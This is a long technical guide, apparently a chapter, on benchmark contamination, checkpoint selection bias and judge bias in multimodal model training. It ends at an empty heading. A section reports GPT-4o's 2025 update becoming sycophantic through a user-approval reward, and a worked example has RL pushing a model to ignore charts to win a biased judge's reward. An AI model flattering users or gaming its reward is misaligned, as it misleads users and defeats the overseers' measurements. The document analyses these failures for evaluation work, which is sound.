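*M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) sets out rules for text, images and video. The text rules look for identical questions and for shared 13-word sequences that cover at least half of an item. They skip questions under 50 characters and treat sequences found in more than 20 training rows as templates. The image rules compare file hashes, which match only identical files, and 64-bit perceptual hashes, which summarise an image's coarse structure and count as a match if they differ in at most four bits. The video rules compare identifiers and three frames from each clip. Together, the rules removed 203 rows from the SFT data and 1,024 from the RL data, leaving about 193,000 prompts in the RL data. The sales question has only 36 characters, so the text rules would skip it and only the image rules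 could catch it.

Those rules would probably miss the redrawn chart, and one leaked seed can produce many redrawn charts. Kondic and colleagues made an average of ten synthetic samples per seed. At that rate, 100 test charts among the seeds would produce about 1,000 synthetic samples. Removing test items from the seeds takes much less work than searching for their descendants later, but it doesn't help if the generator was trained on the benchmark.

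### From leaked items to an inflated score

Let s be the share of the benchmark that leaked, a the accuracy the model would have had without the leak, and b its accuracy on the leaked items. Then

```
score     = (1 − s)a + s·b
inflation = s(b − a)
```

If a model scores 60% on questions it hasn't seen and 95% on leaked ones, leaking 3% of the benchmark raises its overall score by about 1 point, and leaking 30% raises it by 10.5. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller leak would probably go unnoticed. It could still decide a close comparison between two models, or between two checkpoints of the same model.

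The formula assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the others. If the model would have answered 80% of the leaked items correctly anyway, a 30% leak adds only 4.5 points.

The share of the benchmark that leaked can differ greatly from the share of training images that match a test image. Suppose a training set has 1,000,000 images and a benchmark has 1,000. If 300 test images each have one copy in the training set, only 0.03% of the training images match, but 30% of the benchmark has leaked. If 10,000 training images are variants of five test images, 1% of the training images match, but only 0.5% of the benchmark has leaked. With the same accuracies as before, leakage inflates the benchmark score by 10.5 points in the first case and by less than 0.2 in the second.

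*ViCLIP-OT* (2026) found that 401 of the 558 test images (71.9%) in KTVIC, a Vietnamese image-text dataset, were near-duplicates of images in the project's training set. That left only 157 test images, so the developers also tested on images from KTVIC's training split that had no match in the project's training set.

### Copy detection in FineVision

Wiedmann and colleagues searched FineVision, their collection of public datasets, and three older collections for test images from 66 public benchmarks. They used SSCD, a copy-detection network that gives similar vectors to an image and a slightly cropped or brightened copy of it. They flagged every training image whose vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to that of a test image, then retrained a model on each collection without the flagged images. The table gives their results, with the number of flagged images calculated from the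 rates.

| Collection | Training images | Share flagged | Number flagged | Drop in average score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | about 61,000 | 2.8 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | about 54,000 | 2.7 points |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | about 124,000 | 3.7 points |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | about 176,000 | 1.6 points |

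FineVision has the lowest share of flagged images but the largest number, so its low rate partly reflects its size. The rates don't measure how much of each benchmark leaked. They also don't predict the drops well, since The Cauldron has the highest rate but Cambrian-7M had the largest drop.

The score drops also reflect more than leakage. At a threshold of 0.95, the search missed some copies of hand drawings and wrongly flagged some charts that shared a template with a test chart but showed different numbers. Those charts are legitimate practice in reading charts, so removing them could lower the score even if nothing had leaked. Even a true copy may come with a different question that teaches a useful skill.

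A control run that removed the same number of unflagged images from the same sources and task types would help separate the effect of leakage from that of lost practice, but Wiedmann and colleagues do not describe one. If the score fell by 1.6 points without the flagged images and by 0.6 in the control, about 1 point would be attributable to leakage. The control would be imperfect because the flagged images probably resemble the test images more closely than the unflagged ones do. Checking which questions the model now gets wrong would therefore also help. A loss concentrated on test images that had a match suggests that the model had been recalling them, while a loss spread over the whole benchmark suggests that it lacks practice.

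The team released FineVision with the flagged images still in it because a match does not prove a leak. Anyone who trains on the public version has to remove them, using the search tool and test-image vectors the team published.

### Rewritten test items

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied rewrites in text-only models. They searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's published training data for "semantic duplicates", which are worded differently from a test item but close enough in content that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a Python benchmark, and for 76% of the CodeForces programming problems. No single published decontamination method removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates, and all the methods combined removed 10.9% for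 CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

The team then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewrites of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. When rewrites made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. The team calls this proportion of rewrites the natural rate of duplication, but the figure must come from other benchmarks, because the search found no duplicates of MuSR.

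If a leak also helps with questions that did not leak, deleting the leaked ones from the test will not fully correct the score. Suppose the 3% leak in the earlier example also raises accuracy on the remaining questions from 60% to 65%. The full test then overstates the model's accuracy by 5.9 points, and a test on the unleaked questions alone still overstates it by 5 points.

However, equal gains on both halves could mean that the model had practised this type of puzzle. As a control, the team fine-tuned on the training items most similar to MuSR, which barely changed the score. But even those items weren't much like MuSR, so this control can't rule out practice. A better control would use new puzzles of the same type, written by someone who hadn't seen the test. A chart pipeline has the same ambiguity if its prompts include examples from a benchmark, since the generator may produce practice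 for the whole benchmark without copying any item. Testing on charts from an unrelated source shows whether the skill carries over.

### Looking for signs in the trained model

Developers can't search training data they don't have, such as the data behind another company's language model. They have to look for signs of leakage in the model's behaviour, and every method depends on an assumption.

| Test | Sign of leakage | Assumption |
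|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the answer options | Accuracy falls | Only memorised items depend on the order |
| Mask words in a caption and in its paraphrase | The model fills in the original better | The paraphrase is equally easy |
| Change the image so that another answer is right | Accuracy falls | The changed items are no harder |
| Shuffle the whole dataset | The model finds the published order more probable | The published order has no pattern of its own |
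| Compare the model's confidence with other models' | Some items seem unusually familiar | The models' confidence scores are comparable |
| Remove the image | The model still answers correctly | Guessing and general knowledge can't explain it |

Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) introduced the option and caption tests for multimodal models in *Both Text and Images Leaked!* To check the option test, they added 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA to the training data of a LLaVA-1.5 model. Its accuracy rose from 61.4% to about 70.4%, averaged over three placements of the questions in the training data. Shuffling the answer options then lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, while the clean model's accuracy did not fall. The test therefore detected the leak, but the contaminated models still scored about 67.4% after shuffling, so the drop understates how much the leak inflated accuracy by about two-thirds.

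Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, found that shuffling answer options was an unreliable way to detect contamination in models they had fine-tuned directly on test sets. They proposed changing the image instead. In one example, the speed limit on a road sign changes from 35 to 45 while the rest of the scene stays much the same. A model that has memorised the item gives the old answer instead of reading the new one from the sign.

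Their pipeline picks a new answer at random, has GPT-4o describe an image that fits it, and generates that image using the outlines of the original image as a guide. People then discard items without a clear answer. That left 478 of the 1,500 questions in MMStar, a general visual benchmark. The next table gives accuracy on those questions for clean models and for copies fine-tuned on the test set for three epochs. The fine-tuning used LoRA for LLaVA and full training of the language model for Qwen.

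| Model | Original images | Changed images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, contaminated | 54.3% | 38.2% | −16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, contaminated | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 |

The changed questions are much easier than the originals, so the method misses small leaks. It flags a model when accuracy falls, but if only part of a benchmark leaked, the rise on the clean questions would offset the fall on the leaked ones. If each group behaves as in the table, about 66% of the benchmark would have to leak before the LLaVA model's overall accuracy fell, and about 27% for the Qwen model. Comparing items individually partly avoids this problem. A developer who suspects certain items because their images match training images can compare results on those items with results on the rest.

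In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tested contamination detectors by including BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that is very unlikely to have trained on medical benchmarks, so a sound detector should not flag it. Two methods failed this check. The first looked for questions on which a model was much more confident than the other models, and the second for questions that were unusually easy for several models. On the SLAKE benchmark, both gave BLIP-2 much the same result as the medical models. The first method fails when some models have low confidence scores across the benchmark, because every remaining model then seems familiar with all of it.

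The dataset-order test did better, but it also produced a false alarm. It flagged both LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2 on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions. The published file groups questions by source slide, which gives the order a pattern that any model can pick up. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, the test flagged all five models in the audit but not BLIP-2, which is much stronger evidence of exposure. The test can only detect a model that saw the questions in their published order, so it would miss rewritten or reshuffled items.

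Xu and colleagues also searched 1.85 million figures from medical papers for close matches to test images. With one image encoder, 19.8% of SLAKE images had an extremely close match, and with a stricter one, 4.2% did. The team inspected all 20 images flagged under the strict criteria and found that the matches were the same kind of scan from the same angle but of different patients, with at most one possible duplicate. Scans of different people can look so alike that a high similarity score can't establish that an image was copied.

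Later training can also hide signs of contamination. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that RL for reasoning in text-only models weakened the signals detectors rely on, while much of the inflated score remained. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated, and developers should also test the checkpoint from before RL.

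The method in *MIRAGE* (2026) cleans the benchmark instead of judging the model. It gives every candidate model the questions without the images and removes any question that at least one model answers correctly. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If five models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right on about 76% of them. The remaining questions also depend on which models took part, so scores aren't comparable with those from a different group of models. The remaining questions may also include leaked ones that a model recalls only when it is given the image.

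### How much exposure changes a score

None of these detectors measures how many points a leak added to a model's score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this directly for text-only programming tasks. Each of its 2,048 new SQL or Python tasks was missing one value, which the model had to choose from four candidates. A private list determined the right choice, so a model that hadn't trained on the list could only guess.

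Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and tested both copies on every task. The effect of exposure is the difference in score between the copy that had seen a task's answer and the copy that hadn't, averaged over all tasks. Comparing the two copies on the same task prevents differences in difficulty between leaked and unleaked tasks from affecting the result.

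| Model | Tasks | Original wording | Paraphrased | Tables or fields renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | +3.2 points | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | +7.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | +10.7 | +10.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | +4.3 | +4.1 | +4.5 |

Every 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Paraphrasing the test barely reduced the benefit, and renaming the tables and fields reduced it in only two of the four cases. The size of the benefit doesn't apply to ordinary leaks, because each answer appeared 64 times in training. Singh also trained only one pair of copies for each combination of model and language, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

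The same design would work for charts. A developer could draw 400 charts from invented data, add 200 of them with their answers to one small training run and the other 200 to a second, and test both students on all 400. The standard error would be about 3 points, small enough to detect a 10-point effect. Adding redrawn versions to the training runs instead of the originals would measure the effect of synthetic rewrites.

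### Test questions in base models

A multimodal model usually starts from an existing language model, which may have memorised test questions before the developer adds any images. In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues found clear evidence of this in some text-only base models, which have had only pretraining (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, 2026). They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, although none of these appeared in the input.

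The team counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K. The team then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every leaked item wrong but still includes it in the total.

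| Base model | Average over 20 benchmarks | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last under the adjusted score, which is deliberately harsh because it gives no credit for leaked questions, even those the model could have solved anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2 to 17.2, but only about 20% of the questions can still earn credit, and the model got about 86% of those right. It also got 97% of the remaining questions right on OpenBookQA and all six on HumanEval.

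Those results have at least three possible explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. The model may be good at these tasks, it may have seen the remaining questions without reciting them, or training on the leaked questions may have helped it answer the others. Qin and colleagues note that finding no matches doesn't prove the training data were clean. Matches can also be misleading on WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, because a model can often write the second sentence after seeing the first, without having seen it in training. All four models matched 13% to 14% of that benchmark.

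The grading rules for agent benchmarks can also leak into training data. Qin and colleagues checked whether agents' attempts at Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks, stated grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests. An automatic judge found such statements in 9 of 63 attempts by Kimi-K3.1-Pro and 1 of 63 by its predecessor. Searching training data only for leaked questions would miss these rules, so developers of screen agents should also search for the scripts that grade the tasks.

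### Replacing the questions

Replacing a benchmark's questions with new ones avoids old leaks, but the new questions must measure the same skills. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates this replacement for MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. The system describes what each MMBench task measures and searches for suitable recent images, limiting keyword searches to the past year. Models then write a question, an answer and a plan for deriving the answer from the image. Separate tools carry out the plan, and a language model that can't see the image must reach the same answer from the tools' text output. One update produced 5,900 questions in one to two hours for about $30.

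People who checked samples of the questions found that 96.06% of the answers were correct, which implies about 230 wrong answers in the full set. Across six models, the average scores on the old and new versions had a rank correlation of 0.83. For individual skills the correlation was only 0.43, so the new version is better for comparing overall ability than for tracking one skill.

To look for memorisation, Liu and colleagues compared how confident Qwen2.5-VL was on the original wording of each question and on a paraphrase. The average difference was 0.0118 on MMBench and 0.0060 on the new version, and both were statistically significant. But Qwen2.5-VL came out before the models that wrote the new questions, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so it can't have memorised those questions. The smaller difference must have another cause, such as awkward paraphrases, and the same cause may explain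 about half of the difference on MMBench.

The models used to build the benchmark can also affect its rankings. In the main version, which used GPT-5 Mini to specify the tasks and collect the images, Qwen2.5-VL scored 83.1% and Qwen3-VL 80.4%. When the team used Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL for those steps instead, Qwen3-VL came first with 82.5% and Qwen2.5-VL scored 80.0%. One reversal is weak evidence, but a model that helps to build a test should not be ranked on it without a second version built by other models.

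Models can score lower on new questions for reasons other than leakage of the old ones. *LiveClin* (2026), a regularly updated clinical benchmark with images, reports that leaked questions inflate scores on older material, while outdated medical knowledge lowers scores on newer material. New questions about long-established facts would help separate the two effects. Once a benchmark is public, however, the next training set can include it, and a recently uploaded image may be a copy of an older one.

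### An order of work

1. **List the tests before collecting data.** The list should include internal tests and grading scripts. For each test item, store the image hash, the copy-detection vector, the question and the answer. For charts, store the plotted values as well.
2. **Screen the seeds before generating anything.** Give every seed an identifier and copy it to each record made from that seed. If a leak turns up later, the developer can then remove all its descendants together.
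3. **Search the finished dataset.** Start with identical files and questions, continue with near copies of images, and then use text embeddings and a model judge to look for rewrites. For charts, compare the values.
4. **Check the thresholds by hand.** For each type of image, look at 50 pairs just above the threshold and 50 just below. Photographs, charts and scans will probably need different thresholds.
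5. **Remove the leaks and train a control.** On a small model, compare the full dataset, the dataset without the matches, and a version without an equal number of similar unmatched records.
6. **Test the trained model.** Use changed images for the suspect items and new questions for the rest, and include the checkpoint from before RL.

Anyone comparing two datasets should screen both for test material in the same way. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI Team, 2026), a curated dataset raised a model's average score on 20 benchmarks by 11.7 points over the uncurated version. The team decontaminated both versions and started both models from the same language model, so anything that language model had memorised was common to both. The paper's comparisons with other companies' models lack these controls.

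Developers who publish a score should name the benchmarks they screened, give the matching rules and thresholds, and report how many training records they removed. They should also report what share of each benchmark matched, since readers can't work that out from the share of training images that did. If some matches remain in training, developers can report accuracy on the matched and unmatched questions separately: "Of 2,500 questions, 75 matched training data. Accuracy was 61.1% overall, 95% on the matched questions and 60% on the others." They should also name the starting model and the generators, and state whether anyone was able to search the data used to train them.

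## Choosing a checkpoint and reporting its score

A benchmark with no leaked items can still give an inflated score if the developer uses it to choose among checkpoints. Although the score enters no gradient, developers use it to select a checkpoint, data recipe or reward design, and the resulting model often generates the next round's data. If the benchmark favours a checkpoint that is good at guessing over one that reads the bars in a chart, the guessing checkpoint will write the answers for the next round of charts.

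### The best of twenty equal checkpoints

Suppose each of twenty checkpoints would get 60% of all possible chart questions right, and the developer tests them on 1,000. The standard error of each score is

```
σ = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 1.55 points
```

Only luck can put one of several equal checkpoints ahead, so the highest score is almost certainly too high. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of K scores exceeds the truth on average by

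```
excess = κ_K σ
```

where κ_K is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws it is about 1.87, so the winner should score about 62.9%, which is 2.9 points too much. Trying five data recipes with twenty checkpoints each makes 100 attempts, for which κ is 2.51 and the excess 3.9 points. The excess grows slowly with the number of attempts, and testing on four times as many items halves it.

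Checkpoints that share test items show less of this effect. An easy set of questions raises all twenty scores together, which doesn't help any of them win. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, therefore split the measurement error into a part that all candidates share and a part that belongs to each candidate alone. Only a candidate's own part affects the choice. For equally accurate checkpoints its size is

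```
σ_own = √( d / 2n )
```

where n is the number of items and d the share of items that exactly one of two checkpoints gets right. Unrelated checkpoints at 60% accuracy would differ on 48% of items, which gives 1.55 points again. Checkpoints from one run usually agree far more. If they differ on 12% of items, σ_own is 0.77 points and the excess falls to 1.4.

Real checkpoints differ in true accuracy, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a better checkpoint. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation s, the winner's expected lead in score over the average checkpoint is κ_K √(s² + σ_own²), and a fraction s²/(s² + σ_own²) of that lead reflects higher true accuracy. The table uses s = 1 point and, again, twenty checkpoints.

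| σ_own | Winner's lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 points | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.77 points | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Testing every checkpoint on the same items thus improves both the choice and the accuracy of the winner's score.

### Reused test sets and close rankings

The excess can build up when a developer repeatedly uses the same set to select. Hu and Tang had Qwen text models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of items. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. When a newer model started from an already good instruction, its score on the 16 items used for selection rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while its held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

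In these loops, requiring the winner to beat the current version a second time, on the other half of the items, gave no better final result than keeping whichever version scored higher. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The loops changed instructions, not parameters, so these numbers don't carry over to checkpoints.

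Public rankings have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's excess on 14 benchmarks by resampling the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark with 500 tasks, they repeatedly drew 268 tasks with replacement, ranked the models again, and measured how far the winner's score in each draw exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the average excess down to match the full 500 tasks. Each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, so the method accounts for the models being tested on the same tasks.

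| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | Adjusted | Models in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 of 173 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 36.5 | 35.8 | 5 of 12 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 of 81 |

The top group contains the models whose order the tasks can't determine. In 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated excess of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points by ranking models on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half. A team could run the same procedure on its own checkpoints, but it corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for leaked items or unreported attempts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 11 open-weight models and found the same upward bias in tuned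 models. It points out that a confidence interval around the winning score doesn't fix this bias, because the interval leaves the estimate unchanged.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders can't correct for attempts they don't know about. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers and a Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could privately test many variants there and publish only one. It counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on the separate vision leaderboard.

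To see how much scores vary by chance, they submitted the same 8-billion-parameter vision model twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different candidates for a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1097 and 1059. They also simulated the gain from private testing, but they report it as about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary and about 50 points for 20 in their main text.

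Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the size of the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and says this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive after release. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, likewise reports negligible differences among 50 identical submissions. Arena added that the two scores for the identical model have overlapping confidence intervals, and that any company may test variants.

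The published ranges do overlap, but that doesn't answer the complaint. They extend about 21 points either side of each score, which implies a standard error near 11 if they are 95% intervals. Two identical models would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high. This excess shrinks with more votes, which fits Arena's lower figure. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

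New votes remove luck from a variant's score, which a fixed benchmark offers no way to do. But they don't remove real differences in how much voters like each variant's style, so a company with 27 variants can still pick the one voters like best. The programmer Simon Willison criticised Arena's first reply for not addressing this incentive to cherry-pick. Arena has since said that if a company tested more than ten models in parallel, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. Singh and colleagues wanted every private score published.

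### When more test items make the choice worse

A biased judge makes selection errors systematic, so a larger test doesn't correct them. Suppose recipe A produces a model with 60% accuracy and recipe B one with 62%, but the judge gives A's style an extra 5 points. An unbiased judge would pick B 82% of the time with 1,000 items per model and 99.8% of the time with 10,000. The biased judge picks B 8% of the time with 1,000 items and practically never with 10,000, because B wins only when sampling noise overcomes A's 3-point lead, and a larger test reduces that noise.

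A leaked benchmark has the same effect. If recipe A's data contain test items, A gets the same few extra points in every comparison, and the team will tend to keep the data collection method that lets in the most test material.

Judges also tend to favour models related to themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four families of text models, each judging answers from all four. It held the answers fixed and changed the judge, because comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others mixes favouritism with differences in answer quality. That comparison had made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased. With the answers fixed, Yi's answers won 49.7% of the time with a Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. The advantage from having a judge in the same family ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families and averaged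 6.7, far more than the median gap of 1.09 points between neighbours in the top ten of one leaderboard.

Judges' partiality toward text from their own model family is partly explained by familiar wording. Such text was easier for them to predict, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%. The models tested are old, and the panel agreed with human verdicts only 57% of the time, so today's judges may be less partial.

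*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* found that all 12 multimodal models it tested as judges favoured their own captions, even after adjusting 1.29 million scores for each judge's strictness and each captioner's quality. Most pairs of Qwen-based models also favoured each other. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption, which mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two other LLaVA models that had inherited parts of its training pipeline, so a teacher used as the judge will probably favour students trained on its data. Combining five judges nearly eliminated the self-preference without reducing agreement with people, at least for captions.

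### One judge at every stage

The damage compounds if the same judge filters the data, supplies the reward and chooses the checkpoint. Suppose 5% of the generated answers ignore the chart, and the judge accepts 80% of these when they are fluent but only 60% of answers based on the chart. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer ignores the chart by 80/60. In RL, the average reward is 0.8 for answers that ignore the chart and 0.6 for answers based on it, and with β at 0.1 this difference multiplies the odds by another 7.4 at the optimum. If the share of answers that ignore the chart varies between 25% and 45% across the final checkpoints, the judge gives the highest score to the checkpoint at 45%.

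| Stage | Answers that ignore the chart | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Generated data | 5% | 61% |
| After filtering and SFT | 7% | 61% |
| After RL | 34% | 67% |
| After choosing a checkpoint | 45% | 69% |

The acceptance rate never falls, even as nearly half the answers come to ignore the chart. New test questions would not reveal the fault if the same judge graded them. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) uses the title's term for cases like this, where a system is failing but every measurement in use looks normal. Here, a program that compares the answers with the plotted values would find the fault at once.

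### Benchmarks that don't need the picture

Even with a perfect answer key, a benchmark can reward the wrong skill. The models in *MMGist* (2026) answered, from the text alone, 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a set of science diagrams, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, a test of college-level subjects. *MIRAGE* reports that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks without any images. In the same paper, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters was fine-tuned on the public training questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model tested, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

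Some of this is ordinary knowledge, and some comes from patterns in how people or programs wrote the questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) separates the two by training a text-only model on part of a test set and testing it on the rest. The model's accuracy rose by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, which build questions from templates, but little on MMMU. A student trained on synthetic questions from similar templates could learn the same patterns and be selected without reading images any better.

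Harder benchmarks reduce the problem. On *KMMMU* (2026), a multi-subject Korean test, removing the images cut Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 45.2% to 20.4%, which is still 45% of the original score.

The prompt used in the no-image test also matters. In *MIRAGE*, accuracy fell markedly when the prompt told the model to guess because the image was missing, so a baseline with that prompt can make a benchmark seem to depend on images more than it does. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests models with the image and question together, with each alone, and with only the answer options, which shows whether the options give the answer away. But its prompts also mention that the image is missing, so leaving the normal prompt unchanged is the stricter test.

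### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case of a favourable score leading to a bad release is an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, released on 24 and 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o is multimodal, but the fault was only in its text behaviour.

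The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

The update generally did well in offline tests, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began returning to the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

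The A/B test used thumbs ratings among its measures, so user approval helped both to train the model and to choose it. A model that had learned to please users would be likely to do well in that comparison. The testers supplied the only independent signal, and the release process gave it too little weight. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking a release over behavioural concerns even when the A/B results are good. It hasn't established how much each change contributed, and its account includes no scores.

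### A selection protocol

A team with 4,000 checked test items could divide them like this:

| Set | Items | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 1,000 | Adjusting prompts, data mix and rewards, as often as needed |
| Choosing | 2,000 | Ranking all the candidates |
| Reporting | 1,000 | Testing the chosen checkpoint and the starting model, once |

All questions about one image, document or template belong in the same set, so that near copies in one set can't inflate the score on another. If the team changes the model after seeing its score on the reporting set, that set has been used to choose the model, and the next report needs new items.

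Using separate sets to choose a checkpoint and report its score keeps a lucky result in selection from inflating the reported score, but it doesn't remove a judge's bias. People or a program should therefore grade the reporting set. If neither is possible, the team should use a judge from a model family that wasn't used for filtering or rewards. The team should also test the finalists with the normal prompt but no images. Suppose one checkpoint scores 70% with images and 55% without, while another scores 68% and 45%. The first scores higher with images, but images add 23 points to the second's score and only 15 to the first's. The team shouldn't choose on this gain alone, because a checkpoint that knows less can show a larger gain just by scoring lower without images. Pairs of charts with different correct answers to the same question are a fairer tie-breaker.

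If two checkpoints score differently on 12% of the 2,000 items used to choose between them, the standard error of the difference in their overall scores is about 0.8 points, so leads under about 1.5 points are best treated as ties. The team can break a tie by comparing accuracy on rare categories and by having people read answers from each finalist without knowing which checkpoint produced them. It should decide beforehand what to do if those readers object to the top scorer.

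The team should publish the number of attempts behind its score, counting every recipe, reward design, random seed and checkpoint it compared. For example, it could write, "We ranked 100 checkpoints from five recipes on 2,000 items. The top checkpoint scored 63.4% on those items and 61.0% on 1,000 unused items (95% interval 58% to 64%). Without the images, it scored 41% on the unused items."

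## Testing the updated model, tracing a fault and undoing it

A fair score measures how good the chosen checkpoint is, but not whether a particular batch of data helped or harmed it. To judge that, the developer has to know how the same model would have turned out without the batch.

### Training with and without the batch

The most reliable test is to train twice from the same checkpoint, once with the batch and once without, and to repeat both runs with several random seeds. The seed controls the order of the data, among other things, and changing it alone can affect the score. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter text models three times on each of 25 corpora. For some corpora, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points on most tasks.

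Suppose the developer tests a batch of stacked bar charts. Three runs without the batch score 69%, 70% and 71% on questions about such charts, and three runs with it score 64%, 66% and 68%. The average drop is 4 points, with a standard error of 1.3. Because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, the 95% interval is wide, from a drop of about 8 points to a gain of about 0.1. Five runs of each kind with the same spread would narrow it to a drop of between 1.5 and 6.5 points.

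The developer also has to decide what replaces the batch in the run without it. *DecoupleMix* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added one dataset for reading text in images (OCR) to a 4-billion-parameter model's training mix in three ways. The table gives the score changes in points.

| How the dataset entered | OCR tests | Largest change in another area | Average of 16 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
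| Total budget and OCR share fixed, OCR sources rebalanced by a set rule | +0.3 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Added on top of everything else | +1.5 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| OCR share fixed, new data crowds out other OCR sources | +0.5 | 2.3 | −0.3 |

Simply adding the dataset gave the largest OCR gain, but it also raised the share of OCR data in the mix, so the gain doesn't show that this dataset was better than the OCR data already there. The first method avoids that problem. But the comparison has no error bars, and the overall differences are tiny. If the average varied by half a point between seeds, a developer would need about 50 runs of each kind to measure a 0.2-point difference with a standard error of 0.1.

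### When a small or short run is enough

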